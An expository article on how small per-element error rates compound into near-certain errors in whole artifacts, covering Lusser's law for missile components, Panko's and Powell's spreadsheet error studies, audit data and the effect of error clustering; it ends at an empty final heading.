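# How small error rates per element add up to a near-certain error in the whole

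## The formula and its assumptions

Spreadsheets, computer programs, contracts and safety specifications consist of many small parts, any of which can be wrong. People who study errors usually measure them per part, as a share of formulas or lines, but people who rely on the finished thing need to know the chance that it contains any mistake. That chance can be close to certainty even when the error rate per part is very low. The arithmetic connecting the two numbers takes a few lines, and engineers have used it since at least the early 1950s, when they were trying to understand why missiles built from good components so often failed.

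An artifact is the whole thing that somebody makes and judges, such as a spreadsheet or a specification. An element is the unit for counting errors, such as a formula in the spreadsheet, an instruction in a list, or a clause in the specification (one of the logical requirements that must all hold). The per-element error rate, p, is the probability that one element is wrong. The whole-artifact error probability, P, is the probability that at least one element is wrong.

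### From one element to the whole

The easiest route to P goes through the opposite event, that nothing is wrong. An element that is wrong with probability p is right with probability 1 − p. If an error in one element makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that two elements are both right is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that n elements are all right is (1 − p)^n. An artifact either has no errors or has at least one, so

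P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a spreadsheet has 100 formulas and an error rate of 1% per formula, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 0.366. The chance of at least one error is 63.4%. Each further formula multiplies the chance of an error-free spreadsheet by 0.99, so that chance never reaches zero, but by 300 formulas it is below 5%.

For small p there is a handier version. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so (1 − p)^n is very nearly e^(−pn), and

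P ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

In this form, the result depends only on the product pn. A thousand elements at 0.1%, a hundred at 1% and fifty at 2% all have pn = 1, so the approximation gives 63.2% for each; the exact values are 63.2%, 63.4% and 63.6%. The approximation is always a little too low, because the logarithm of 1 − p is slightly less than −p, but by less than one percentage point for every combination in this table of exact values.

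| Per-element error rate (p) | 10 elements | 50 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 95.1% | >99.99% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% | 99.8% | >99.99% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% | >99.99% | >99.99% |

While pn is well below 1, P is close to pn, so ten elements with an error rate of 0.1% each give a P of about 1.0%. As n increases further, P grows more slowly because it cannot exceed 100%. It reaches one half when (1 − p)^n = 1/2, which is at about n = 0.69/p, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. An artifact is more likely than not to contain an error once it has 693 elements at an error rate of 0.1%, 69 at 1%, or 14 at 5%.

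### Lusser's rule for missile parts

Reliability engineers call the same multiplication the product law of series components, or Lusser's law, after the German aircraft designer Robert Lusser (1899–1969). Parts are in series when the failure of any one makes the whole system fail. In Lusser's version, each part can have its own reliability, or probability of working, and the system's reliability is the product R1 × R2 × … × Rn. If every part has reliability 1 − p, the product is (1 − p)^n.

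Accounts disagree about which missile led Lusser to the rule. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace it to the V-1, the pilotless flying bomb that Germany launched against Britain. They write that the first ten V-1s all failed despite high-quality parts, and that Wernher von Braun's group called in Lusser, a mathematician, as a consultant. Kopp (1996), in *System Reliability and Metrics of Reliability*, says Lusser discovered the rule during tests of the V-2, the ballistic rocket also known as the A4.

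The biography in the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Robert Lusser Collection* fits neither story completely. It lists the V-1 among Lusser's designs, which makes him an odd choice of outside consultant, and describes von Braun, whose rocket was the V-2, as his rival. It also dates the law to his time in Huntsville, Alabama, where he joined von Braun's rocket team in 1953. Since *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* also places him in the V-1 test programme at Peenemünde, the German test site, the evidence favours the V-1 as the missile in question. He may have had the idea during the war and worked it out properly only in Huntsville.

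In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a RAND Corporation paper from July 1952, Carhart considered components that each work 99% of the time. A missile with 50 of them in series works about 60% of the time, and a system with 300 works about 5% of the time. The table's 1% row gives the corresponding failure rates, 39.5% and 95.1%. Carhart also calculated how reliable each component must be to meet a target for the whole missile. If planners accept that 5% of missiles abort, each component may fail only 1% of the time in a missile with five major components, and only 0.1% of the time if the same missile is divided into 50 smaller ones.

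In general, that backward calculation gives p = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n), where δ is the largest acceptable probability of failure for the whole. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive this threshold for long chains of reasoning steps by language models in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*. They also give a simpler, slightly stricter rule, which is that the rate should stay below δ/n. For 100 elements and a 5% limit, the exact threshold is 0.0513% and the simple one is 0.05%, so the simple rule is nearly always enough in practice.

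Lusser drew a stronger conclusion than his rule supported. The reporter Reid Collins, who interviewed him in the mid-1950s, recalls in The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law* that Lusser declared "man can never go to the moon", because there was too much to go wrong. The first landing came in July 1969, six months after Lusser died. The multiplication was correct, but a forecast from it also needs a failure rate for every part and a design in which every part is indispensable, and engineers can change both. Carhart had already listed ways to do this in 1952: better components, better designs, better-trained crews with standard procedures, and standby parts that take over when the first ones fail.

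### The assumptions

The derivation multiplied the chances of being right, which assumes that errors are independent. That assumption fails when one misunderstanding causes several errors, as when an author who has a tax rule wrong writes ten formulas that use it. The hardware equivalent is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several parts fail at once. *Product Rule*, a help page from the software company PTC, covers the extreme case of two parts that always fail together. In series they are as reliable as a single part, so two 90% parts give 90%, where the product rule would give 81%. When errors cluster like this, the formula overestimates P.

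The formula for P also assumes that every element has the same error rate. A spreadsheet with ten complex formulas and ninety simple sums breaks this assumption. Suppose each complex formula has a 10% chance of being wrong and the sums are never wrong, so that the average rate is 1%. Then P is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65.1%, compared with the 63.4% calculated from the average rate. For a given average rate, mixed rates within one artifact always raise P, but usually only slightly.

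Variation in error rates between artifacts has a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. Suppose half of all authors make errors in 2% of their formulas and the other half make none. The average is again 1%, but only 43.4% of 100-formula spreadsheets now contain an error, because the second half's spreadsheets are all error-free. Carhart's history of the V-2 reports a similar difference between groups operating the same rocket. In German combat use, 75% or 80% of the rockets worked, but only 32 of the 68 captured rockets fired in the United States after the war did (47%), so neither group's failure rate would have predicted the other's well.

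The formula also assumes that p stays the same as n grows. Most uses depend heavily on this assumption, since people usually measure a rate on small artifacts and then raise n. The assumption fails if, for example, an author tires and gets 1% of clauses wrong in a short contract but 2% in a contract of 200 clauses. P for the long contract is then 98.2%, compared with the 86.6% predicted from the short-contract rate. If the long contract instead attracts a more careful author who gets 0.5% wrong, P is 63.3%. Only error counts from artifacts of different sizes can show which case applies.

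P, as defined above, is the chance that at least one element is wrong. It equals the chance that the whole fails only under series structure, the assumption that one wrong element makes the whole artifact wrong. Standby parts are the standard exception. Carhart's example is a missile guidance system that works 75% of the time. If the missile carries two, with the second taking over when the first fails, it loses guidance only when both fail, which happens one time in sixteen, so guidance works 94% of the time. This calculation also assumes independence, and here common-mode failures make the whole less reliable. If both systems always fail together, the figure drops back to 75%. A system's structure is easy to misjudge. Kopp describes the P-38, a Second World War fighter with two engines but a generator on only one of them. When that engine stopped, the aircraft ran on its battery, and when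 the battery went flat, the controls of the dead engine's propeller failed and the aircraft crashed. The other engine looked like a spare, but it could not supply electrical power until the designers fitted a generator to each engine.

The whole can also be wrong when every element is right. Pryor (2008) gives cases from spreadsheet reviews in *Correctness is not enough*. In one workbook, the user had to change several other parameters whenever a particular flag went to zero, and users admitted that they sometimes forgot. Pryor also mentions that the company TransAlta reported a $24 million loss from an error in pasting values into a spreadsheet. A count of faulty formulas would include neither error, so in this respect the error-rate formula underestimates the chance of a wrong result.

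The value of n depends on which formulas count as elements. Pryor applied the formula, with an error rate of 1%, to six workbooks she had reviewed, and counted only what she calls unique formulas. These are the root formulas that a person typed, not the copies that fill the rest of a row or column.

| Workbook | Root formulas | P at 1% per root formula | Cells with formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
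| SS2 | 37 | 31% | 10,587 |
| SS6 | 164 | 81% | 3,245 |
| SS4 | 209 | 88% | 30,252 |
| SS5 | 260 | 93% | 20,938 |
| SS3 | 284 | 94% | 144,378 |
| SS1 | 351 | 97% | 67,013 |

If she had counted every formula cell, P would have been indistinguishable from 100% in all six workbooks, including the one with 37 root formulas. The root formula is the more sensible unit because copies repeat the original's mistake, so their errors are far from independent. But the error rate must be measured in the same unit, and Pryor complains that published rates often leave it unclear whether the percentage is of all cells, formula cells or unique formulas. The 31% for SS2 has another weakness, because that workbook did most of its calculation in macros (small programs attached to the spreadsheet), which the count of 37 leaves out.

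The last assumption is that p is the residual error rate, the rate that remains after any checking. If a reviewer catches half the errors in a 100-element artifact, p falls from 1% to 0.5% and P falls from 63.4% to 39.4%. To get P below 10%, the reviewer has to catch nine errors in ten.

Checking each step of a chain and retrying those that fail can make the whole more reliable. Liu and colleagues analyse a procedure that retries a step whenever a check rejects it and keeps the first result that passes. In their hypothetical example, there are 100 steps with up to 12 attempts each, the check rejects half of all attempts, and at most 0.02% of the results that pass are wrong. The probability that all 100 steps come out right is then above 95.6%. Unlimited attempts would raise that guaranteed minimum only to 98.0%, because retrying makes a step less likely to run out of attempts but does not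 remove wrong results that pass the check, and these add up over a long chain.

### Expected errors and the chance of at least one

The expected number of errors in an artifact is np, so 100 elements with a 1% error rate average one error. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because each element adds p to the average regardless of the others. P, however, depends on how the errors are distributed across artifacts.

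In 1,000 workbooks of 100 formulas each, an error rate of 1% per formula gives 1,000 errors, an average of one per workbook. If the errors are independent, about 634 workbooks contain at least one and 366 are clean. If one wrong formula always means that every formula in the workbook is wrong, the 1,000 errors are confined to 10 workbooks and 990 are clean. If every workbook has exactly one error, in varying positions, none is clean. The error rate per formula is 1% in all three cases, but P, the probability that a workbook contains at least one error, is 63.4%, 1% and 100% respectively.

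Without the assumption of independence, P, the probability that the artifact contains at least one error, can lie anywhere between the largest single error rate and the smaller of 1 and the sum of the rates. The lower limit holds because the artifact is wrong whenever the element with the highest error rate is wrong. The upper limit holds because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For 100 elements with a 1% error rate each, P can be anything from 1% to 100%, so the rate and the count alone barely constrain it. A closer estimate requires some knowledge of how the errors depend on each other.

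If p is right and np is small, dependence between errors can make the true P much lower than the formula gives, but only slightly higher. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 elements, the formula gives 9.5%. Dependence could lower P to 0.1% or raise it to at most 10%, the sum of the rates.

Kopp notes that Lusser's law replaced an earlier "weak link" model, which rated a system by its weakest part. Carhart used the same image of a chain more carefully, to argue that a system cannot be more reliable than its least reliable component. The weakest part's failure probability is therefore a lower limit on the system's, and the two are equal only in the extreme case where the other parts never fail unless the weakest one fails too.

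In an intermediate case, formulas come in groups of five, and one mistake makes all five wrong. A hundred formulas then give only 20 independent chances of a mistake. If each has a 1% probability, the probability of at least one error is P = 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2%. The expected number of wrong formulas is still one.

The formula does not need full independence. The chance that all elements are right equals the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first is, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the errors are independent. So if the chance of an error at each step, given that everything before it is right, is at most p, then P is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n. Liu and colleagues use this argument for reasoning chains, where it would be absurd to assume independence because each step builds on earlier results.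 The first error may cause errors in every later step, but these do not change P, which is the chance of at least one error.

The chain rule also shows that the formula gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one error whenever finding the earlier elements correct doesn't make a mistake in the next one more likely. This seems to be the normal case for human authors, since a run of correct spreadsheet formulas, if anything, suggests a careful author. The imaginary workbooks with exactly one error each are an exception, because once 99 formulas have turned out right, the hundredth must be wrong.

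Someone with audit results can check whether errors are independent by dividing the total number of errors by the number of artifacts that contain any. In the example of 1,000 workbooks, independent errors would give about 1.6 per faulty workbook. A much higher figure is evidence that errors cluster in some workbooks, and that P is lower than the formula gives.

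## Panko's spreadsheet with a hundred formulas

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has argued since the 1990s that almost every large spreadsheet contains an error, even though people get very few cells wrong. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) draws on 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets for various tasks. On average, 3.9% of their cells were wrong. Panko calls this the cell error rate, which is p with the cell as the element. He considers 3.9% ordinary because research on human error puts the rate for simple but nontrivial mental actions, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code, at 1% to 5%.

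He then plots P, the probability of at least one error, against the cell error rate, with one curve for 100 cells that feed a result and one for 25. At a cell error rate of 3.9%, P is 98.1% for 100 cells and 63.0% for 25. Across his range of 1% to 5%, P rises from 63.4% to 99.4% for 100 cells and from 22.2% to 72.3% for 25. Panko adds that even if people were ten times more accurate, no company would accept the resulting chance of error. At a cell error rate of 0.39%, P is still 32.3% for 100 cells.

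An earlier conference paper, *Thinking is Bad* (2008), contains the same argument with a misprinted formula. Panko defines C as the error rate per formula and writes that the probability of an error in the whole spreadsheet is approximately C^N, where N is the number of root formulas. With a 5% error rate and ten formulas, that would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. The mistake probably arose because another table in the paper uses C for the accuracy of a single formula, 95% to 98%. With that meaning, C^N is the probability of no error, and the probability of at least one is 1 − C^N.

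Panko must have used the correct version for his table, which covers spreadsheets of 10 to 10,000 root formulas. Two of its entries match: 1 − 0.95^10 is 40.1% for ten formulas at 95% accuracy, and 1 − 0.98^100 is 86.7% for a hundred at 98%. At 99.5% accuracy, the table gives 39.4% for a hundred formulas and 91.8% for five hundred. Panko observes that many people, told that 5% of formulas are wrong, guess a 15% or 20% chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet, which would be about right for one with four formulas.

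Panko has also overstated the effect. In *Hitting the Wall* (1996) he gives the right formula, then claims that a 1% error rate per cell makes an error almost certain in only ten or twenty cells. The formula gives a probability of 9.6% for ten cells and 18.2% for twenty, and it takes 299 cells to reach 95%.

### Which cells count

The hundred formulas in Panko's example are a hundred chances to make a mistake. Most spreadsheets have far fewer such chances than cells, mostly because many cells hold copied formulas. Pryor's six workbooks had between 20 and 508 formula cells for each formula that somebody typed, so a workbook's size is a poor guide to how many formulas its author had to get right.

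Panko cites the size of business spreadsheets as evidence that a hundred formulas is a modest number. A collection of spreadsheets from the energy company Enron, made public through legal proceedings, has 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas and 20,277,835 formula cells, an average of about 2,200 each. He infers that the number of root formulas must be extremely large even after extensive copying. That is surely true of the whole collection, but at Pryor's ratios an average Enron spreadsheet would have between 4 and 112 root formulas. With an error rate of 1%, P would be about 4% at the lower end and 68% at the upper.

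Panko notes that a formula may change in complex ways as it is copied, so dragging it across a row can introduce a mistake that the original did not have. Each act of copying therefore counts as one more element that can be wrong, even if it fills 500 cells.

The other restriction is that only cells used to calculate the result in question count, whether they feed it directly or through other cells, because an error anywhere else cannot affect it. In his 2016 curves, Panko therefore counts cells "in cascades", meaning chains of calculation that lead to a bottom line. The formula gives the same answer whether the hundred cells form one long chain or 25 chains of four, provided that the result depends on all of them.

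In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko asked 72 business students to make a spreadsheet for a bid to build a wall, with one price for lava rock and another for brick. His model solution has 25 cells, including the input numbers. Five of them concern only the lava rock option, so the brick price depends on the other 20. The students made 30 errors, which is 1.7% of the 1,800 cells they would have filled if each had used 25. If errors are independent, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the spreadsheet is 34.3%, but the chance of one that affects the brick price is 28.5%. This gap can be much wider in a large workbook with many separate outputs, so someone who cares about one figure should count only the root formulas that feed into it.

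Pryor did her calculation for whole workbooks and assumed a 1% error rate. The field audits she cites found rates from 0.38% to 2.5%. At 0.38%, the probability of at least one error falls from 81%–97% to 46%–74% for the five workbooks that calculate mainly with formulas. At 2.5%, it is above 98% for all five. Pryor found it difficult to check the predictions against the workbooks, because a reviewer needs to know what a spreadsheet is supposed to calculate. Most of those she saw had no adequate specification, and many took inputs from other spreadsheets whose assumptions were not recorded.

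### Business spreadsheets under inspection

Panko tests his curves on 85 working spreadsheets that inspectors, mostly from commercial auditing firms, examined for several days each. They found errors in 94%. He concludes that the real-world result agrees with the formula, but it would also agree at almost any other error rate. At a 1% rate, the formula predicts errors in at least 95% of spreadsheets with 299 or more root formulas, and it predicts a larger share at every higher rate. For spreadsheets of this size, a share of 94% therefore can't show whether the rate is 1% or 5%.

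Panko's table also doesn't give the number of root formulas in each spreadsheet, so there is no n to put into the probability formula. A 94% share of spreadsheets with errors fits an error rate of 5% per root formula if the typical spreadsheet has 55 root formulas, 1% if it has 280, and 0.1% if it has about 2,800. The probability formula can therefore produce a number like 94%, but that agreement doesn't test the measured error rates.

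The shares depend on what the inspectors counted. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, notes that the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted only spreadsheets that were off by at least 5%, and that its competitor KPMG counted "major errors". British tax inspectors reported only errors large enough to require additional tax. Broader definitions would presumably have produced higher shares. Pryor adds that the selection of spreadsheets could have raised or lowered the shares, since companies may send auditors the ones they suspect most or the ones they have built most carefully.

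The choice of studies matters more. Panko's 2000 survey included two older sets of audits, which found errors in 21% of 19 spreadsheets and 11% of 273. The 2016 table leaves them out. Adding them would lower the share of faulty spreadsheets from 94% to about 30%. Panko's explanation is reasonable, since most of the older audits used methods unlikely to catch the majority of errors. But it relies on an independent view of how many errors there were to catch, so the remaining audits support the formula less than they seem to. *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors*, an August 2024 news article on research led by Pak-Lok Poon, also reported a figure of 94%. Testing the formula against that figure would also require the sizes of the spreadsheets.

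A wrong cell also does not necessarily make the result seriously wrong. Panko wrote in 2000 that an error almost anywhere in a spreadsheet will make a bottom-line value incorrect, which is the assumption of series structure. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) collects the few audits that measured the effect. Errors changed the results by 1.2% in one case and by 16% in another. An audit of three large spreadsheets by Clermont and colleagues found about 3% of cells wrong but no result wrong enough to have severely harmed the company. All of these spreadsheets are wrong for somebody who needs the exact figure, such as a tax authority, but P overstates the danger for somebody who only needs to make the right decision.

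### Smaller spreadsheets from the laboratory

Experiments are a better test because their spreadsheets are small enough for P to be well below 100%. The researchers also know the right answer and can find every error. Panko's 2000 survey lists experiments in which 998 people built 1,170 spreadsheets from written problems. Most of these spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells, yet 51% contained errors.

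If errors are independent, a 51% share of faulty spreadsheets implies a cell error rate of 2.8% for spreadsheets with 25 cells and 1.4% for those with 50. Both rates are within the 1% to 5% range but below the 3.9% average in Panko's 2016 paper, which would make 63% to 86% of such spreadsheets faulty. However, the 51% and 3.9% figures don't cover the same set of studies, and the survey includes many spreadsheets from the easy wall task. Some of the survey's rates also apply only to formula cells, and two of the studies counted errors before the builders had a chance to correct them.

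A comparison within each group avoids most of these problems, but it requires the size of the spreadsheet, which is available for two tasks, the wall and a projected income statement. The income statement comes from *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?* (Panko and Halverson, 1996), in which business students built it alone, in pairs or in groups of four. The model solution has 42 cells, 21 of them formulas. After Panko gave the wall task to 72 students, Teo and Tan gave it to 168 undergraduates, and Panko and Sprague gave it to 102 undergraduates and 43 MBA students, some with experience of building spreadsheets and some without. The predictions in this table assume that every wall spreadsheet has the 25 cells of Panko's solution.

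| Builders | Cells | Spreadsheets | Cell error rate | Predicted share with errors | Observed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income statement, students alone | 42 | 42 | 5.6% | 91% | 79% |
| Income statement, pairs | 42 | 23 | 3.8% | 80% | 78% |
| Income statement, groups of four | 42 | 11 | 1.9% | 55% | 64% |
| Wall, Panko's students | 25 | 72 | 1.7% | 34% | 38% |
| Wall, Teo and Tan's students | 25 | 168 | 2.1% | 41% | 42% |
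| Wall, Panko and Sprague's undergraduates | 25 | 102 | 2.2% | 43% | 35% |
| Wall, MBA students with little experience | 25 | 26 | 2.1% | 41% | 35% |
| Wall, experienced MBA students | 25 | 17 | 1.1% | 24% | 24% |

Most of the predictions are within nine percentage points of the observed share, and the groups are small enough for chance to explain differences of that size. Across the 313 spreadsheets from Teo and Tan's students and the three groups from Panko and Sprague, the formula predicts that 41% would have errors, and 38% did. Counting formulas instead of cells as the elements makes little difference to the prediction. If all of the errors on the income statement had been in the 21 formulas, the rate for students working alone would double to 11.2% and n would halve, and the prediction would change from 91% to 92%.

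The first row is the exception. If errors were independent, 91% of these students' spreadsheets should have contained at least one, but 79% did. With 42 students, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The spreadsheets averaged about 2.4 errors each. Those with errors averaged 3.0, compared with the 2.6 expected under independence. The errors were mildly clustered, and the obvious explanation is that some students were better at accounting than others. This task required some knowledge of accounting, whereas Panko designed the wall task to require almost none.

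Errors on the wall task did not cluster. Panko's 72 students made 30 errors in 27 spreadsheets, or 1.1 per faulty spreadsheet, and only two spreadsheets had more than one error. If errors were independent, we would expect 1.2 per faulty spreadsheet and about five spreadsheets with more than one. Error rates varied widely between elements, since 11 of the 30 errors were the same omission, a failure to allow for the two people on each crew. Accounting for this variation raises the predicted share of faulty spreadsheets only from 34.3% to 35.0%.

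Panko and Halverson's results also show that when P is high, better accuracy lowers it only a little. Groups of four had about a third of the cell error rate of students working alone, but 64% of the groups' spreadsheets still contained errors.

Two more rows of results from the same experiment can't be correct as they stand. Panko and Halverson gave the income statement to 49 MBA students and reported errors in 1.0% of cells and 57% of spreadsheets. With 42 cells, a 1.0% rate is an average of 0.42 errors per spreadsheet. The share of spreadsheets with at least one error can't exceed that average, so even allowing for rounding it could be no higher than 44%. The figures for 16 experienced MBA students, 0.9% and 56%, have the same problem. Presumably the two percentages in each row come from different counts of errors or cells.

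No cell count has been published for a third task, described in Panko (2003), *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, but the formula gives an estimate. People working alone made errors in 4.6% of cells and 86% of their spreadsheets were wrong, which implies 42 cells. Groups of three made errors in 1.0% of cells and 27% of their spreadsheets were wrong, which implies 31. Panko made this task by removing a section from an income statement problem he had used with Halverson, so a size of 30 to 40 cells is plausible, and the numbers are roughly consistent. On average, the people working alone had put the chance of an error in their own spreadsheet at 18%. For 40 cells, that corresponds to one mistake in every 200 cells, but they were making about one in 22.

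An older experiment by Brown and Gould gives some evidence on whether some developers are more error-prone than others. Nine experienced developers built three spreadsheets each, and 17 of the 27 contained errors, including at least one by every developer. If each spreadsheet had the same 63% chance of an error regardless of who built it, the chance that all nine developers would have at least one faulty spreadsheet would also be about 63%. The result is therefore consistent with the developers being about equally fallible, though nine people are too few to rule out moderate differences.

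These experiments are a weaker test of the formula than the close agreement suggests, because the error rate and the share of faulty spreadsheets come from the same spreadsheets. They show that errors in small spreadsheets are distributed roughly as they would be if they were independent. They can't show that a rate measured on 25 cells also applies to a workbook with hundreds of root formulas, as Panko's argument requires. They also cover few kinds of work. In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko complains that researchers have used only a few tasks, and he calls the wall task especially problematic because people make so few errors on it.

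### The 5.2% average

For working spreadsheets, it would be better to use the formula with an error rate measured on them. In 2005 Panko published an average rate of 5.2%, based on 43 audited spreadsheets. At that rate, which is higher than the laboratory average, a spreadsheet with a hundred root formulas has a 99.5% chance of containing an error.

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, show that most of this average comes from a single study. Lawrence and Lee had examined 30 of the 43 spreadsheets, which were financial models for large projects, and Panko entered their rate as 6.9%. But that figure is the share of cells about which auditors raised "issues" when they first reviewed a model. Lawrence and Lee did not define an issue or say how many turned out to be errors. The developers revised each model six times on average before it was finished. The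 6.9% therefore includes issues that may not have been errors and mistakes that the developers later corrected, so it almost certainly overstates the error rate in finished spreadsheets.

Thirty spreadsheets at 6.9%, seven at 0.4%, three at 3.0%, two at 2.2% and one at 1.2% have an average error rate of 5.2%. Without the first thirty, the other 13 average 1.3%. Powell and colleagues also point out that most of the audits gave little or no information about how they defined errors or looked for them. The units may differ as well. Pryor describes Lawrence and Lee's results as shares of unique formulas, while the other rates are shares of cells, and an average of the two has no clear meaning.

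The correction lowers P from 99.5% to 73.0% for a spreadsheet with a hundred root formulas, and from 73.7% to 27.9% for one with 25, so an error in the smaller spreadsheet goes from likely to unlikely. At 300 root formulas P is still 98.0%, so Panko's conclusion about large spreadsheets holds if 1.3% is the right error rate for them.

However, 1.3% is an average across spreadsheets with very different error rates. *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* lists rates of 0.1%, 1.3% and 6.7% for the three that Clermont and colleagues audited. If each had a hundred root formulas, the chances of an error would be 9.5%, 73.0% and 99.9%, an average of 60.8%. Using the mean rate of 2.7% for all three would instead give 93.5%. Three spreadsheets are too few to show how much error rates vary in general, but if they vary this much, an average rate is a poor guide to the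 share of spreadsheets with errors.

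## Audited workbooks in which errors cluster

Two larger audits, both by researchers at Dartmouth College, show how unevenly errors fall across working spreadsheets. In the first, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) asked five organisations for five volunteers each. Every volunteer supplied one workbook, after being asked for one they had built within the past year and understood well. Two researchers audited each workbook independently, checking every unique formula and most of the copies, and pooled their findings. They discussed each suspicious cell or range with the developer and classified it as an error, a poor practice or not an error.

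The auditors raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. The 6.9% rate that Panko took from Lawrence and Lee was the share of cells with issues. If the same proportion of those issues were errors, the error rate would be about 2.1%. This is only a rough guide, because Lawrence and Lee never defined an issue.

| Organisation | Errors in each of its five workbooks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
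| 1 (large company) | 3, 6, 7, 1, 0 | 17 |
| 2 (large company) | 6, 11, 0, 4, 2 | 23 |
| 3 (consulting company) | 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 7 |
| 4 (college) | 22, 4, 0, 0, 44 | 70 |
| 5 (small consulting company) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The 25 counts add up to 117, so the total of 177 in one sentence of the paper is a misprint. Nine workbooks had no errors, including all five from the small consulting company.

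The 25 workbooks averaged 4.68 errors each (117/25). When p is small and errors are independent, the chance that a workbook is clean depends only on its expected number of errors. If all the workbooks also had the same size and error rate, e^(−4.68), or 0.9%, of them would be clean. That is about 0.2 workbooks, but the auditors found nine clean ones. The faulty workbooks averaged 7.3 errors, compared with 4.7 under these assumptions. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) was about 90, or 19 times the mean, whereas independent errors at a common rate would give a variance about equal to the mean.

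Two of the college's workbooks had 66 of the 117 errors, but they do not fully explain the clustering. The other 23 workbooks average 2.2 errors, so we would expect between two and three of them to be clean. If we also leave out the small consulting company, we would expect one of the remaining 18 to be clean, but four were. Differences between the five organisations account for only 28% of the variation in the counts. Most of the rest comes from differences within the college, whose best and worst workbooks came from offices a few miles apart.

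Correcting 47 of the 117 errors left the result unchanged, often because the formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell happened to hold the right value. Fourteen of the 25 workbooks had no error that affected a number. The other 70 errors average 2.8 per workbook, so if they had occurred independently, only one or two workbooks would have had none. The clustering is therefore just as clear among errors that affected results. Some of these errors were large, and the biggest exceeded $100 million.

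### The size of the workbooks

Part of the spread in these counts must come from size, because a larger workbook has more formulas to get wrong. The researchers asked for workbooks with 250 to 10,000 formulas, but some volunteers supplied larger ones. The files ranged from 45 to 7,450 kilobytes and had 2 to 135 worksheets.

Many workbooks can be clean even if every author is equally careful, because workbooks differ in size. Suppose half of all workbooks have 50 root formulas, the other half have 950, and every author gets 1% of them wrong. A workbook of the average size, 500 formulas, would have a 0.7% chance of being clean. But 60.5% of the small workbooks are clean and almost none of the large ones are, so the overall share is 30%. Applying the formula to each workbook's own n and then averaging the results gives the correct share, but this is impossible for these 25 workbooks because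 the researchers recorded data only on suspicious cells.

Powell and colleagues' earlier audit does give error rates per formula. Its 50 workbooks came from companies, a bank, a college, a state agency and websites where software firms post examples. The auditors were students and recent graduates of business and engineering schools, with about ten hours of training in the method. They ran two programs that flag unusual cells, then read the remaining formulas. They could not question the developers, so they accepted a suspicious formula unless they were confident it was wrong.

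The 50 workbooks had 270,722 formulas, and 2,353 of them (0.87%) gave wrong results. These came from 281 separate mistakes, each affecting about eight cells on average. Seven workbooks had no errors. About two thirds had error rates below 2%, and 90% had rates below 5%, but the highest was 17%. Size alone cannot explain this spread, since each rate is a share of the workbook's own formulas. The spread somewhat exaggerates the differences between authors, because copying one bad formula down a long column can raise a workbook's rate a great deal.

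Counting mistakes instead of cells avoids that problem. The workbooks averaged 5.6 mistakes each. If mistakes were independent and equally likely in every workbook, about 0.2 of the 50 workbooks would have none, but the auditors found seven that did.

The researchers also tried a broader definition of error, which included poor practices such as typing a number into a formula instead of referring to the cell that holds it. By this definition, 1.79% of formulas had errors and only three workbooks had none. That made 94% of workbooks faulty, the same share Panko had reported with an average error rate about three times as high.

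### Why clustering leaves more artifacts clean

Suppose half of all authors get 0.1% of elements wrong and the other half get 3.9% wrong, for an average of 2%. In an artifact with 100 elements, a careful author has a 90.5% chance of making no errors and a careless one has a 1.9% chance. The average of the two is 46.2%, so 53.8% of artifacts contain at least one error. Applying the 2% average to every author would instead give 86.7%.

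The two halves do not cancel out because an author with the average error rate has only a 13.3% chance of producing a clean artifact. A more careful author can raise that chance by 77 percentage points, but a less careful one can lower it by only 11 because it is already low. The curve of (1 − p)^n against p flattens as p rises, so the average of (1 − p)^n over authors with different error rates is always greater than (1 − p)^n at the average p.

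| Elements | P if every author has a 2% error rate | P if half have 0.1% and half have 3.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 53.8% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | >99.99% | 81.6% |

With ten elements the difference hardly matters, because an artifact with an average of 0.2 errors is usually clean whoever makes it. With a thousand, nearly every careless author makes a mistake, so P depends almost entirely on the careful authors, 37% of whom still produce a clean artifact. An average error rate is not enough to determine how many authors are careful.

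Variation in error rates between the elements of one artifact raises P slightly, because the chance of an error-free artifact is the product of each element's chance of being correct, and for a given average a product is largest when its factors are equal. If ten elements each have a 20% chance of being wrong and the other ninety are never wrong, the average is still 2%, but P rises by about 2.5 percentage points to 89.3%. The same average with variation between authors lowered P by 33 points. Real artifacts have both kinds of variation, but differences between authors usually matter much more once an artifact is large enough to average at least one error.

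### What chip makers did about it

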